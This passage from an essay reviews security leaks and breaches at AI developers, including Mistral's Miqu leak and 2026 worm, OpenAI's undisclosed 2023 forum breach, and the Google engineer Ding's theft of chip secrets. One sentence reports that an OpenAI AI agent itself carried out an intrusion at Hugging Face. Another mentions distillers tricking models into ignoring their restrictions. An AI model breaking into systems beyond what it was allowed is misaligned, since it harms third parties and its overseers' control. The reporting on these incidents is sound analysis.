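After Mensch's post, a Hugging Face user did ask for the model to be removed, in a discussion headed *Ethical issue(s)*. The user argued that leaving it up was disrespectful to a company that had given the community so much, and would make other companies less willing to share. Biderman had raised the same worry about sharing after LLaMA. Most replies were hostile or mocking. One person promised to upload the model again if Hugging Face deleted it, and another was already putting it on a torrent. A third,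 who also wanted it to stay, asked Hugging Face to check with Mistral before doing anything, because the company did not seem to mind.

The replies show why a takedown notice would have achieved little. It would also have annoyed developers, and Mistral's business relied heavily on their goodwill. Mistral's legal position was no stronger than Meta's, since it would have been claiming copyright in a model it had built from another company's model.

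The files also had little value to Mistral by then. Mensch wrote that the company had made good progress since, and told readers to "stay tuned". It launched Mistral Large 26 days later, on 26 February. A company would probably be less relaxed if its newest model leaked, so Miqu is a poor guide to how a developer would respond to such a leak.

Reporters treated Mistral's loss of control over a model as proof that it was a serious competitor. VentureBeat thought that a freely available model as good as GPT-4 would be a watershed for the whole field, and TechBriefly suggested that OpenAI might have to worry about the competition. They hoped for an open release, but Mistral at first sold access to Mistral Large without publishing the weights. The leak did not put investors off, since the company closed its next funding round in June, though that hardly shows that the leak attracted them. Its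 effect on customers is less clear. Some may have worried about Mistral's control over its models, but a prospective customer could also notice that Mensch had protected whoever was at fault by not naming them.

### Was the leak deliberate?

Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked the model itself, partly because it had released Mixtral in a similar way, through a torrent link with almost no explanation. Mensch's good humour and his hint about a better model added to the suspicion, as did the timing, a month before a launch.

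But Mistral had no need to stage a leak. Its open releases had already brought it plenty of attention under its own name, and their licence let companies use the models. Miqu appeared without Mistral's name or a licence, and for a few days someone else might have taken the credit. The leak also exposed the model's reliance on Llama 2. If it had been staged, Mensch would have had to invent a guilty customer, and each of the few early customers would have known whether the story was true and could have told a reporter.

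No customer has publicly contradicted Mensch, and no evidence has emerged that the leak was staged. The simplest reading is that Mistral did not intend the leak and that Mensch quickly made good use of it. The employee, or someone else at the customer, could settle the matter by coming forward.

### NovelAI, 2022: an intruder and an announcement

In October 2022, fifteen months before Miqu, an intruder broke into the software repositories of Anlatan, a small American AI developer, and stole code and model weights. Anlatan owns NovelAI, a subscription service that writes stories and draws pictures in the style of Japanese animation. The stolen files were soon circulating as a torrent. They included the weights of NovelAI's image model, which Anlatan had built by further training Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download.

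NovelAI announced the breach on Twitter within days, telling users that an intruder had got into its GitHub account and other repositories and taken proprietary software and source code. Unlike Mistral, it had urgent reasons to speak. Its subscribers typed private stories into the service and paid by card, and an intruder who can read a company's code may find a way to its customers' data, so users needed to know whether to change their passwords. Nobody had broken into Mistral's systems in the Miqu leak, so its customers didn't need to change theirs.

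Anlatan, the owner, also tried to get the files taken down by complaining to GitHub about repositories that offered "links and means" to obtain its software without permission. Anlatan said it had now caught the same user twice "distributing our model and development code". Meta later made a similar complaint over the script that downloaded LLaMA.

NovelAI had more to lose than Mistral because subscribers were paying for the stolen image model, while Miqu was an old model that Mistral was about to replace. Hobbyists built a family of free image models on NovelAI's weights despite Anlatan's notices, and they later built on Miqu's weights too. NovelAI still stayed in business. Only a minority of people can run a leaked model on their own computer, and many subscribers would rather pay than try.

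### Mistral's source code, 2026

In May 2026, two years after Miqu, Mistral suffered an actual breach. A worm written by a criminal group called TeamPCP reached the company through TanStack, a widely used set of tools for building websites. The worm hid in free software components, stole passwords and keys from programmers who installed them, and used those credentials to contaminate other components.

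Mistral (2026) published an advisory on 12 May, within a day of the attack. The worm had uploaded contaminated versions of the JavaScript and Python packages that customers install to connect their software to Mistral's models. Each set stayed online for about three hours. The JavaScript versions contained a mistake and did nothing, but the Python version stole credentials from any Linux computer that ran it. Mistral listed the version numbers, the commands for finding them and the address that the malicious code contacted, so customers could check their systems within minutes. It told affected customers to replace every key those machines could access. Mistral traced the problem to one developer's device and reported no effect on its "global infrastructure". It closed the investigation on 14 May.

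TeamPCP was meanwhile offering Mistral's source code for sale. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes an advertisement in which the group offered about 450 repositories (5 GB) for $25,000 and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week. The listed names included "mistral-inference-internal", apparently software for running models, and "pfizer-rfp-2025", which looks like a bid for work from the drug company Pfizer. The group offered no samples, so outsiders could not test the claim. Apostol pointed out in *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* that Mistral did not confirm it in the advisory.

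Mistral admitted a little more to the press than in its advisory. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* quotes its statement to the security news site BleepingComputer, in which Mistral acknowledged that the attackers had compromised a code management system. It said that the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe. Mistral thus confirmed a breach and implied that it had lost some less important code, without accepting the hackers' account of how much they took. The statement is compatible with the advisory if "global infrastructure" means the computers that run Mistral's services, but a customer who read only the advisory would not have learned that anyone had got into the code system. *Security advisories*, Mistral's index of customer notices, still had no entry about stolen code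 in September. Mistral reserves that page for events that may require customers to act, which may explain the omission, though if the file was real, Pfizer might have thought this event did.

On 17 September 2026, an advertisement headed "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported the next day that Mistral denied anyone had broken into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on offer looked a lot like the material from May. Mistral has confirmed one breach in 2026 and denied a second.

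Old code could easily have come back on the market without a new break-in. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that TeamPCP had earned only a few tens of thousands of dollars from all its thefts, and had let other gangs use what it stole in return for a share of any ransom. Police in Western Australia arrested two alleged leaders on 26 August, three weeks before the new advertisement, but by then other criminals may have had copies. An analyst from Google's security subsidiary Mandiant had been inside the group since March, with access to its store of stolen credentials. Google first warned Amazon, Microsoft and other providers so that they could cancel the keys, then sent several hundred notices to the victims. Cancelling a key makes every stolen copy useless, but Mistral had no equivalent remedy for its source code. It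 has not published a list of what the thieves took.

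## OpenAI's internal forum, 2023: kept from the public for over a year

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. Executives told the staff at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April, and also informed the board of directors. The public learned of the breach about 15 months after that meeting, when The New York Times reported it on 4 July 2024. By comparison, when a worm reached Mistral in 2026, the company warned its customers within a day.

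### What OpenAI confirmed

Almost everything the public knows about the breach comes from that article, which relied on two anonymous sources familiar with the incident. They said the intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. If so, the intruder got descriptions of the technology but no weights. The Times did not report how the intruder got in, how much they copied or which models the staff had been discussing.

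OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and declined to publish its size, design or training method. Employees probably discussed GPT-4 on the forum, so the thief could have read some of these details.

The only part of the story on the record is a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprint of the Times article, prints it in full. Responding to criticism from a former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bourgeois referred to the incident, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". She thus confirmed that there had been an incident and that the board knew, but not what the intruder took, who the intruder was, or whether OpenAI had called the police.

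SecurityWeek's later summary, *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, attributed to OpenAI the assurance that source code and customer data were safe, but in the Times article the reassuring details came from the two anonymous sources. The Star's reprint, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, lacks both the mention of the board and the end of Bourgeois's statement. The Times may have added them after it first published the story.

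The Times disclosed in the article that it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Bourgeois objected to Aschenbrenner's description of the incident, but her statement did not contradict what the two sources told the Times.

### The reasons for keeping quiet

The two sources also said that executives decided against a public announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives did not think the theft threatened national security, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

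The first reason is a good one as far as OpenAI's customers are concerned. Unlike NovelAI's subscribers in 2022, they did not need to change passwords or cancel keys.

As a general rule, though, it would let a company lose its most valuable research without telling anyone. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) of Gladstone AI, their firm that studies AI and national security, interviewed researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers generally believed that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Experts have that kind of conversation in writing on a staff forum.

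Even people who worried about AI disagreed about how much harm the theft could do. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that if someone else had her company's latest technology, it would probably not be hugely harmful to society. OpenAI's executives could reasonably have taken a similar view of some forum posts a year earlier. But Amodei was talking about harm to society, and a rival could still have gained a great deal from the same material.

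The second reason depends on knowing who the intruder was, and nobody has explained how OpenAI knew. The person may have contacted the company to boast or to demand money, which would have given the executives solid evidence. The company's own records would have been much weaker evidence. They can show which account the intruder used, when, and from what internet address, but intruders commonly connect through a rented server or a stranger's hacked computer. Finding the person then requires records from the hosting company or email provider, which police can get a court order to obtain. Providers often delete such records after a few months, so evidence can be lost if the police are not told quickly.

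A company's own search can therefore miss a government connection, and finding none is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose that one in ten intruders at AI companies works for a government, and that a company's own investigation uncovers the connection a third of the time. Both figures are invented for illustration. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance that the intruder works for a government falls from 10% to

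(0.1 × 2/3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 2/3) ≈ 7%

If a police investigation that uncovers such connections four times in five found none, the chance would fall to about 2%. The executives may well have been right about the intruder, but they gave up the best way to check.

Even correctly identifying the intruder would not have shown where the material went, because a private individual can sell it. TeamPCP later tried to sell what it said was Mistral's code.

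Neither reason explains why OpenAI did not tell the FBI. Breaking into a company's computers is a federal crime whether or not a government is behind it, and a company can report it to the FBI without telling its customers or the press. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a disruptive investigation, or feared that agents would ask to see confidential systems. Many companies have those worries, but the Times's sources did not mention them. In 2023, no law written for AI developers required OpenAI to report the theft, though lawmakers have since passed some.

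### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

The April meeting made some employees fear that China or another foreign adversary could steal OpenAI's technology. The Times reported that it also exposed divisions in the company over how seriously to take the risks of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner became the best-known critic of OpenAI's security. He worked on the superalignment team, which the company set up in mid-2023 to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people.

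Leopold Aschenbrenner gave his account on 4 June 2024, a month before the Times article, in an interview with his friend, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and members of the leadership, most of whom called it helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

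By his account, the board then pressed the executives about security, and within days the executives told him they were very unhappy. The human resources department gave him a formal warning. He said someone there also told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about preparing for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this absurd, since OpenAI had publicly announced a four-year plan for superalignment in 2023. He also said OpenAI told him explicitly that it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because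 of the earlier warning over the memo.

Bourgeois told the Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". OpenAI had not responded to an early report on his interview, Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. More than a week after the interview, Zvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI still had not responded and warned readers that they had heard only one side. Accounts also differ on who received the leak. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, cited the news site The Information in writing that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking to journalists, while Aschenbrenner mentioned only researchers.

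Both sides agree that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was a leak, but they disagree about whether the memo was the deciding factor. A written record of the dismissal meeting could settle this, but neither side has published one. SecurityWeek's writer thought the memo was the more likely cause, but offered no evidence beyond the interview.

Both sides had something to gain from their version. Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm based on his AI forecasts, and he discussed the firm in the same interview. He also acknowledged that he had probably been annoying at times and not very diplomatic. But he had turned down nearly $1 million in OpenAI shares because accepting them meant signing an agreement that would limit what he could say. The dismissal didn't harm his career. His essay series Situational Awareness complained that AI companies compared their security with that of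 "random tech startups". Fortune (2025) describes how he turned the series into the basis for a $1.5 billion hedge fund.

### Was there a second incident?

The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent the memo to the board after the forum breach and that he had alluded to the breach on the podcast. This is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's and Bourgeois's accounts. Aschenbrenner described an incident that happened while he worked at OpenAI, some weeks after he first wrote the memo, but Bourgeois said the forum breach happened before Aschenbrenner arrived.

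If Bourgeois and Aschenbrenner are both right, OpenAI had another major security incident in the second half of 2023 that nobody has described publicly. A footnote to Patel's transcript may point the same way. Patel had originally linked the words about the incident to a different event from the one Aschenbrenner meant, and the footnote corrects this. Patel does not say what the link was or identify the right event.

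Aschenbrenner may have misremembered the order of events, learned about the forum breach late and thought it was new, or called something "major" that OpenAI would not. Still, a second incident is a real possibility, and OpenAI could easily rule it out by saying what he was referring to.

### What nobody could do for 15 months

OpenAI's employees knew about the breach, so they could watch for suspicious messages and be more careful about what they posted on the forum, but they could not easily warn anyone else. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) later described exit agreements that OpenAI routinely gave departing employees, under which anyone who criticised the company at any point in their life could lose shares they had already earned. Whistleblowers also alleged to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that staff needed OpenAI's consent before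 giving confidential information to federal authorities.

OpenAI released former staff from the ban on criticism in late May 2024, and the Times published its story six weeks later. The change may have made the two sources more willing to talk, but they have not said so, and they still insisted on anonymity.

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI privately told other AI companies how the intruder got in. Those companies held the same kind of conversations on similar systems, and a call from OpenAI's security staff would have let them search their own records that week. OpenAI could have shared the method without revealing anything the thief had taken.

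Investigators could not search for the thief while the records were fresh, or compare the break-in with others. If the same person then targeted another company, nobody there had a name or internet address to watch for.

OpenAI also kept the breach secret while Washington was first working out how to deal with AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate on 16 May 2023, about a month after the staff meeting. In July, OpenAI joined other companies in voluntary commitments to the White House, which included investing in security to protect unreleased weights. Altman also took part in the Senate's private forum on AI that September. The lawmakers at these events had not heard of the breach, so they could not ask about it. Knowing about the theft might not have changed the commitments, but it would have helped test whether they were adequate, because the thief had taken ideas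 and the security commitment was about weights.

The stolen material was also losing value throughout. If better methods went on halving the necessary computing power every eight months or so, the pace in RAND's follow-up study, the requirement fell over the next 15 months by a factor of

2^(15/8) ≈ 3.7

By the time the Times published, a rival using only the methods of April 2023 would therefore have needed almost four times as much computing power to match the leaders. The thief, or anyone who bought the material, could have got most of its value before the public learned of the breach.

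Having to fix the weakness first could have justified waiting a few weeks or even months. But Bourgeois said that OpenAI had addressed the incident before Aschenbrenner joined, so this reason no longer applied by the second half of 2023.

### What the article changed

The Times did not describe the method, and the material was more than a year old, so publication gave attackers very little help and left security staff at other companies with almost nothing to check.

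The clearest result was a letter to Altman from five US senators, dated 22 July 2024, which the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) published. News reports other than the Times article, about OpenAI's safety work and its treatment of staff, prompted most of its twelve questions. In the two about security, the senators asked whether employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's cybersecurity and how the company protected its models and research from theft by criminals or foreign adversaries. They cited the Times article in a footnote to the question about theft.

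Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. According to NDTV, he wrote that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage", and that employees had ways to raise concerns. Warren and Trahan followed up on 8 August, asking how many reports had come in through OpenAI's anonymous line for staff, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalised any of the employees involved. Those questions would have covered a case like Aschenbrenner's if he had used the line, which opened about a year after the breach.

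It is easy to credit the article with too much, because OpenAI was making other changes around the same time.

| Date | Change at OpenAI or in Congress | Did the article contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anonymous line for staff concerns | No, it came first |
| May 2024 | Former staff freed from the ban on criticism | No, it came first |
| May 2024 | New Safety and Security Committee | No, it came first |
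| June 2024 | General Paul Nakasone joins the board | No, it came first |
| 22 July 2024 | Senators ask about theft of research | Yes, they cited it |
| October 2024 | OpenAI announces a failed attack on its staff | Possibly, but OpenAI gave no such reason |

Nakasone, who had led both the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber Command, was appointed a few weeks before the Times report, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, so his appointment was not a response to that report. The breach itself may have played a part, since the board already knew about it. The executives also knew, and may have tightened security in 2023 without telling anyone. If they did, those improvements resulted from the theft, not its publication.

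OpenAI's announcement in October 2024 was a better sign, because it named the attackers and described their method, which other companies need to know. Fortune (2024) reported that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malicious attachments to OpenAI staff. The group could have taken screenshots and copied data if anyone had opened one, but OpenAI said its filters had stopped the emails. However, the company was announcing a success, which is much easier than announcing a theft.

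The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI regulation, responded to the article with *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach*, which argues that if one person could break in, China, North Korea or a criminal gang could too. This is a fair reply to the executives' reasoning, because a breach by a less capable intruder reflects worse on the company's defences. But it doesn't show that a state could have taken the weights. The two anonymous sources said that OpenAI kept its models on separate systems, which the intruder never reached.

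### The Mixpanel notice, November 2025

OpenAI told the public much sooner when hackers stole data about its customers. In November 2025, hackers breached Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI paid to analyse how people used its website for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), Mixpanel detected the attack on 8 November and found that the hackers had got in through a deceptive text message. Mixpanel sent OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) the next day.

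The notice said the hackers might have names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, and account identification numbers. It said they did not have chats, passwords, payment details or the keys that let customers' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI told users that they did not need to change their passwords, but that they should be suspicious of messages claiming to come from the company and turn on a second login check. It stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers. In December it corrected the notice to say that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users, whom it had already contacted individually.

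OpenAI notified users one day after it received the data, but 18 days after Mixpanel detected the attack. In between, Mixpanel had told OpenAI that it was investigating. Users were therefore exposed to convincing fake emails for more than two weeks, although OpenAI could not have told them exactly who was affected before it had the data.

The executives' reasoning in 2023 would also have led to this notice, so it doesn't necessarily show a change of heart. They had kept quiet about the forum breach because the intruder took no customer information, whereas the Mixpanel hackers took only customer information. Disclosure was also easier in 2025 because the fault was a supplier's, the affected users had to be told, and Mixpanel's other customers would probably have talked about the breach anyway.

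A better test would be another theft of research from OpenAI's own systems, but the company's best-known disclosure since then concerned a break-in at another company. In July 2026, five days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion, OpenAI acknowledged that its own AI agent had carried it out, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar.

### How many other breaches stayed secret?

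Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI investigated the leading AI companies from 2022 to early 2024, and write that people inside them said states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of its work. For the 2025 report, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading US developer. A former senior intelligence official told them of non-public cases in which China had obtained unpublished Google research.

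A former OpenAI researcher described two security weaknesses at the company. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out without anyone noticing. The researcher said that staff had reported both and that OpenAI left them unrepaired for months.

The interviews are good evidence that employees worried about security and felt that managers ignored them, but much weaker evidence of actual thefts. Harris and Harris do not name the models, the companies or the dates, and they blacked out parts of the report. Weak security also does not prove that a theft happened. An employee who knows that anyone could copy the weights may well conclude that someone has, and the word "probably" in the joke suggests this kind of reasoning. Harris and Harris also wanted the government to take a much larger part in AI development, and the testimony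 supported their case.

Other accounts add less than they seem to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security staff at major AI companies say, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. His account is second-hand and again includes a "probably". The Washington Times (2024) reported on staff running experiments on laptops without proper supervision, but this came from Gladstone's own earlier research. Employees of these companies form a small circle, so several stories may come from the same few people.

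Although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights, Gladstone's sources could still be right if the victims kept quiet. The victims may also never have noticed. The former OpenAI researcher's second weakness would have left no trace, and a company cannot announce a theft it knows nothing about. The share of breaches that becomes public through the company is

share detected × share of detected breaches disclosed

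The public hears of 10% of breaches if companies detect 40% and announce a quarter of those, but also if they detect 10% and announce them all. These figures are invented too, but they show why nobody can tell how secretive companies are from the number of known breaches. In the first example the remedy is a reporting rule, and in the second it is better detection.

The US government made its own accusation on 23 April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused mostly China-based actors of large-scale distillation, copying American models from their answers. He wrote that they used thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricked the models into ignoring their restrictions.

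This complaint is about people questioning a company's models. It involves no break-in and does not show that anyone entered a staff forum or copied weights, although headlines about stolen secrets can give that impression. Defense One (2026) noted that Kratsios named no company. In February, Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company can count these exchanges because they pass through its own service, but it can rarely count what a silent intruder does.

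The accusations do show that AI companies don't always keep quiet. According to Semafor, US companies had recently begun sharing information about distillation attempts with each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* adds that the administration promised to share information too, and that a House committee had approved a bill under which the government would publicly list the culprits and could impose sanctions on them. Other companies lacked roughly this kind of help after the forum breach. But OpenAI would have had to admit a breach to warn its rivals about the forum, whereas a company can share a list of fraudulent accounts without admitting that anyone got past its defences.

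## Google's AI chip secrets: disclosed by criminal prosecution

In the last days of 2023, Google discovered that one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, had copied confidential documents about its AI chips and supercomputers. About a week later, it went to the FBI, which OpenAI had not done after the break-in at its staff forum. The public learned of the theft on 6 March 2024, when the FBI arrested Ding and federal prosecutors in San Francisco unsealed an indictment against him.

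The case has produced an unusually full public account of secret theft from an AI developer, much of it sworn testimony. Prosecutors also made public claims that they could not prove. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government.

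### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. Google trains models such as Gemini on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and also buys GPUs. A large model does not fit on one chip, so Google links thousands of chips into a supercomputer and spreads the work across them. Ding's job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about this hardware and software.

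The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories. Three cover the TPUs: the internal specifications of the chip's main parts, the design and performance of the chips and the machines that hold them, and the software that runs them. Two cover the machines Google builds around GPUs and the software that coordinates them. The other two cover the hardware and software of Google's SmartNIC, a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines.

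The documents about getting thousands of chips to work together were probably more useful to a start-up than the TPU designs, since a reader could apply some of the ideas to chips already on the market. Ding's own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that divides work among the chips in a supercomputer. In November 2023 he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's system and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

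### How he got it past Google's controls

According to a detailed account of the trial in The Wire China, a news magazine that covers China's economy, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work MacBook, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022. Two more rounds in the following months brought the total to nearly 600, and he continued until 2 May 2023.

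Ding was looking for work in China at the same time. In June 2022 Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. He helped Rongshu look for investors, then left in April 2023 and set up Zhisuan. Prosecutors said at the trial that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

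Google's software for flagging uploads of confidential material relied on clues such as the Google identifiers of a document's authors or the internal folder the document came from. Matt Linton, a member of the Google security team that investigated Ding, testified that copying and pasting had removed those clues.

The amount of ordinary traffic also hid the uploads. Google's monitoring software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. At that rate, over the 346 days between Ding's first upload and his last, it would have recorded

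6 million × 346 ≈ 2.1 billion events

The government eventually counted 1,255 documents, so Ding accounted for about one event in 1.7 million. A rule that simply counted the files each employee sent to a personal account, without examining their contents, might still have caught him, since 129 in one day was presumably unusual. But nobody outside Google knows how many honest employees such a rule would have flagged.

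### How Google found out

Google first became suspicious of Ding in early December 2023, when he uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and security staff worried that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video at 9 a.m. California time. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m., and Fuller testified that the room was very dark and Ding looked dishevelled.

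Ding said he was not looking for another job and signed an affidavit that he had permanently deleted any non-public Google information in his possession. Fuller then closed the case. Google's records already contained evidence of a year of earlier uploads, but Google did not find it until three weeks later.

Google should also have noticed that Ding was abroad. He had given his badge to his intern and asked her to swipe it now and then so that he would appear to be in the office. According to the indictment, Google had an alert for when an employee's badge and computer seemed to be in different places, and it automatically limited network access for employees who travelled to China. Yet Ding uploaded files from Google's network while he was in China, and Google failed to act on the mismatch between his badge and his laptop.

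On the night of 28 December, two days after Ding resigned, someone outside Google told the company about a pitch he had given in Beijing. Nobody has publicly identified that person. At the pitch, on 24 November, Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. Google cut off his network access within about an hour of the tip. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it. Google then searched his past activity and found the uploads.

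Google's security staff collected Ding's laptop and phone on 4 January 2024, and the company referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched his home on 6 January, when he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the following day.

Google noticed a small upload, accepted Ding's explanation, and looked again only because of the tip, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is only partly right to credit Google with detecting the theft. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats had been "horrific". Ding had copied the documents using only software that comes with every Mac.

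### How much he took

News reports give very different totals for the theft, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | When the government or a witness gave it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's first personal account | First indictment, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | The same account, in a later count | Second indictment, February 2025 |
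| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything he uploaded in 2022 and 2023 | Trial, January 2026 |
| 105 documents | Those the government alleged were trade secrets | Trial |
| 2,425 pages | Pages the government alleged contained trade secrets | Trial |
| 66 files | The separate upload that Google noticed in December 2023 | Trial |

Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the figures of 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, refers to "more than two thousand pages", evidently the 2,425 pages. The Hacker News (2026) changed this to more than 2,000 documents, about 19 times the number the jury had to consider.

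The government treated about one document in twelve, and one page in six, as a trade secret. The rest may still have been confidential under Google's rules. Prosecutors had good reason to base the charges on only the strongest documents, because they had to prove that each of the seven categories contained a trade secret.

### The two crimes

To convict someone of stealing a trade secret under federal law, prosecutors must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took or copied it without permission. They must also show that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine for each count.

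Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count. It involves the same act as trade secret theft, but the defendant must have intended or known that it would benefit a foreign government, an organisation that such a government controls, or its agent. Before the trial, Ding argued that the charge could not apply because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, ruling that the law requires neither a government's involvement nor a handover of the secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The benefit can be strategic, tactical or reputational as well as financial.

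The two crimes therefore differ in intent. An engineer who copies her employer's designs to sell them to a private company commits theft of trade secrets. If she knows that the buyer is a state-owned laboratory, it can also be economic espionage. If she copies the designs in April to start her own business, and only thinks of looking for state customers in September, she has probably committed only theft. The Ding case depended on a similar gap between copying the designs and seeking state customers.

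Both crimes require a real trade secret, so prosecutors also had to show that Google took reasonable steps to protect its documents. This is why the indictment covers guards, cameras, badge readers and staff training in such detail. The steps do not have to work every time, but a company that reports a theft to prosecutors should expect them to publicly describe its security as reasonable, and witnesses to testify about how the thief got around it.

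### Ding's defence

The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of theft. In February 2025 a grand jury returned a second indictment with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for each category of secrets. Ding pleaded not guilty to all counts, and the trial opened on 12 January 2026.

Ding's lawyers told the jury that the files were personal notes, taken to help him remember his work. There was some evidence for this, since he had used the Notes app heavily from his first day at Google, including to summarize a self-help book. But the habit does not explain why he turned his notes into PDFs and sent them to a personal account in the same months that he was talking to a Chinese employer. He also knew that the documents were confidential. When Rongshu's chairman messaged him in August 2022 about Google's internal library, Ding replied that the documents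 were subject to confidentiality requirements but that knowledge was not, once someone had left the job.

The defence also argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Its technical expert, Steve Novak, testified that it was very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reported that the prosecution called its own expert, a computer science professor from MIT, and sought to show through him and another witness that the technology was secret and extremely valuable. Novak may well have been right about replication, but that would not settle whether the documents were trade secrets, because a document can save a competitor months of trial and error without being enough to build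 the whole system.

Ding's third argument was that he had never passed the files to anyone. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had shared them, or opened them after uploading them, although he copied them to his own computer in December 2023. The argument could not clear him of theft, because the law does not require passing the files on. It mattered more later, when the judge had to decide how much harm he had done.

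"You can be a bad employee," Lora Krsulich, one of his lawyers, told the jurors. "That is not a crime." They convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January, after an 11-day trial and less than three hours of deliberation. Each count covered a category of documents, so the jurors probably did not have to agree about every document.

### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

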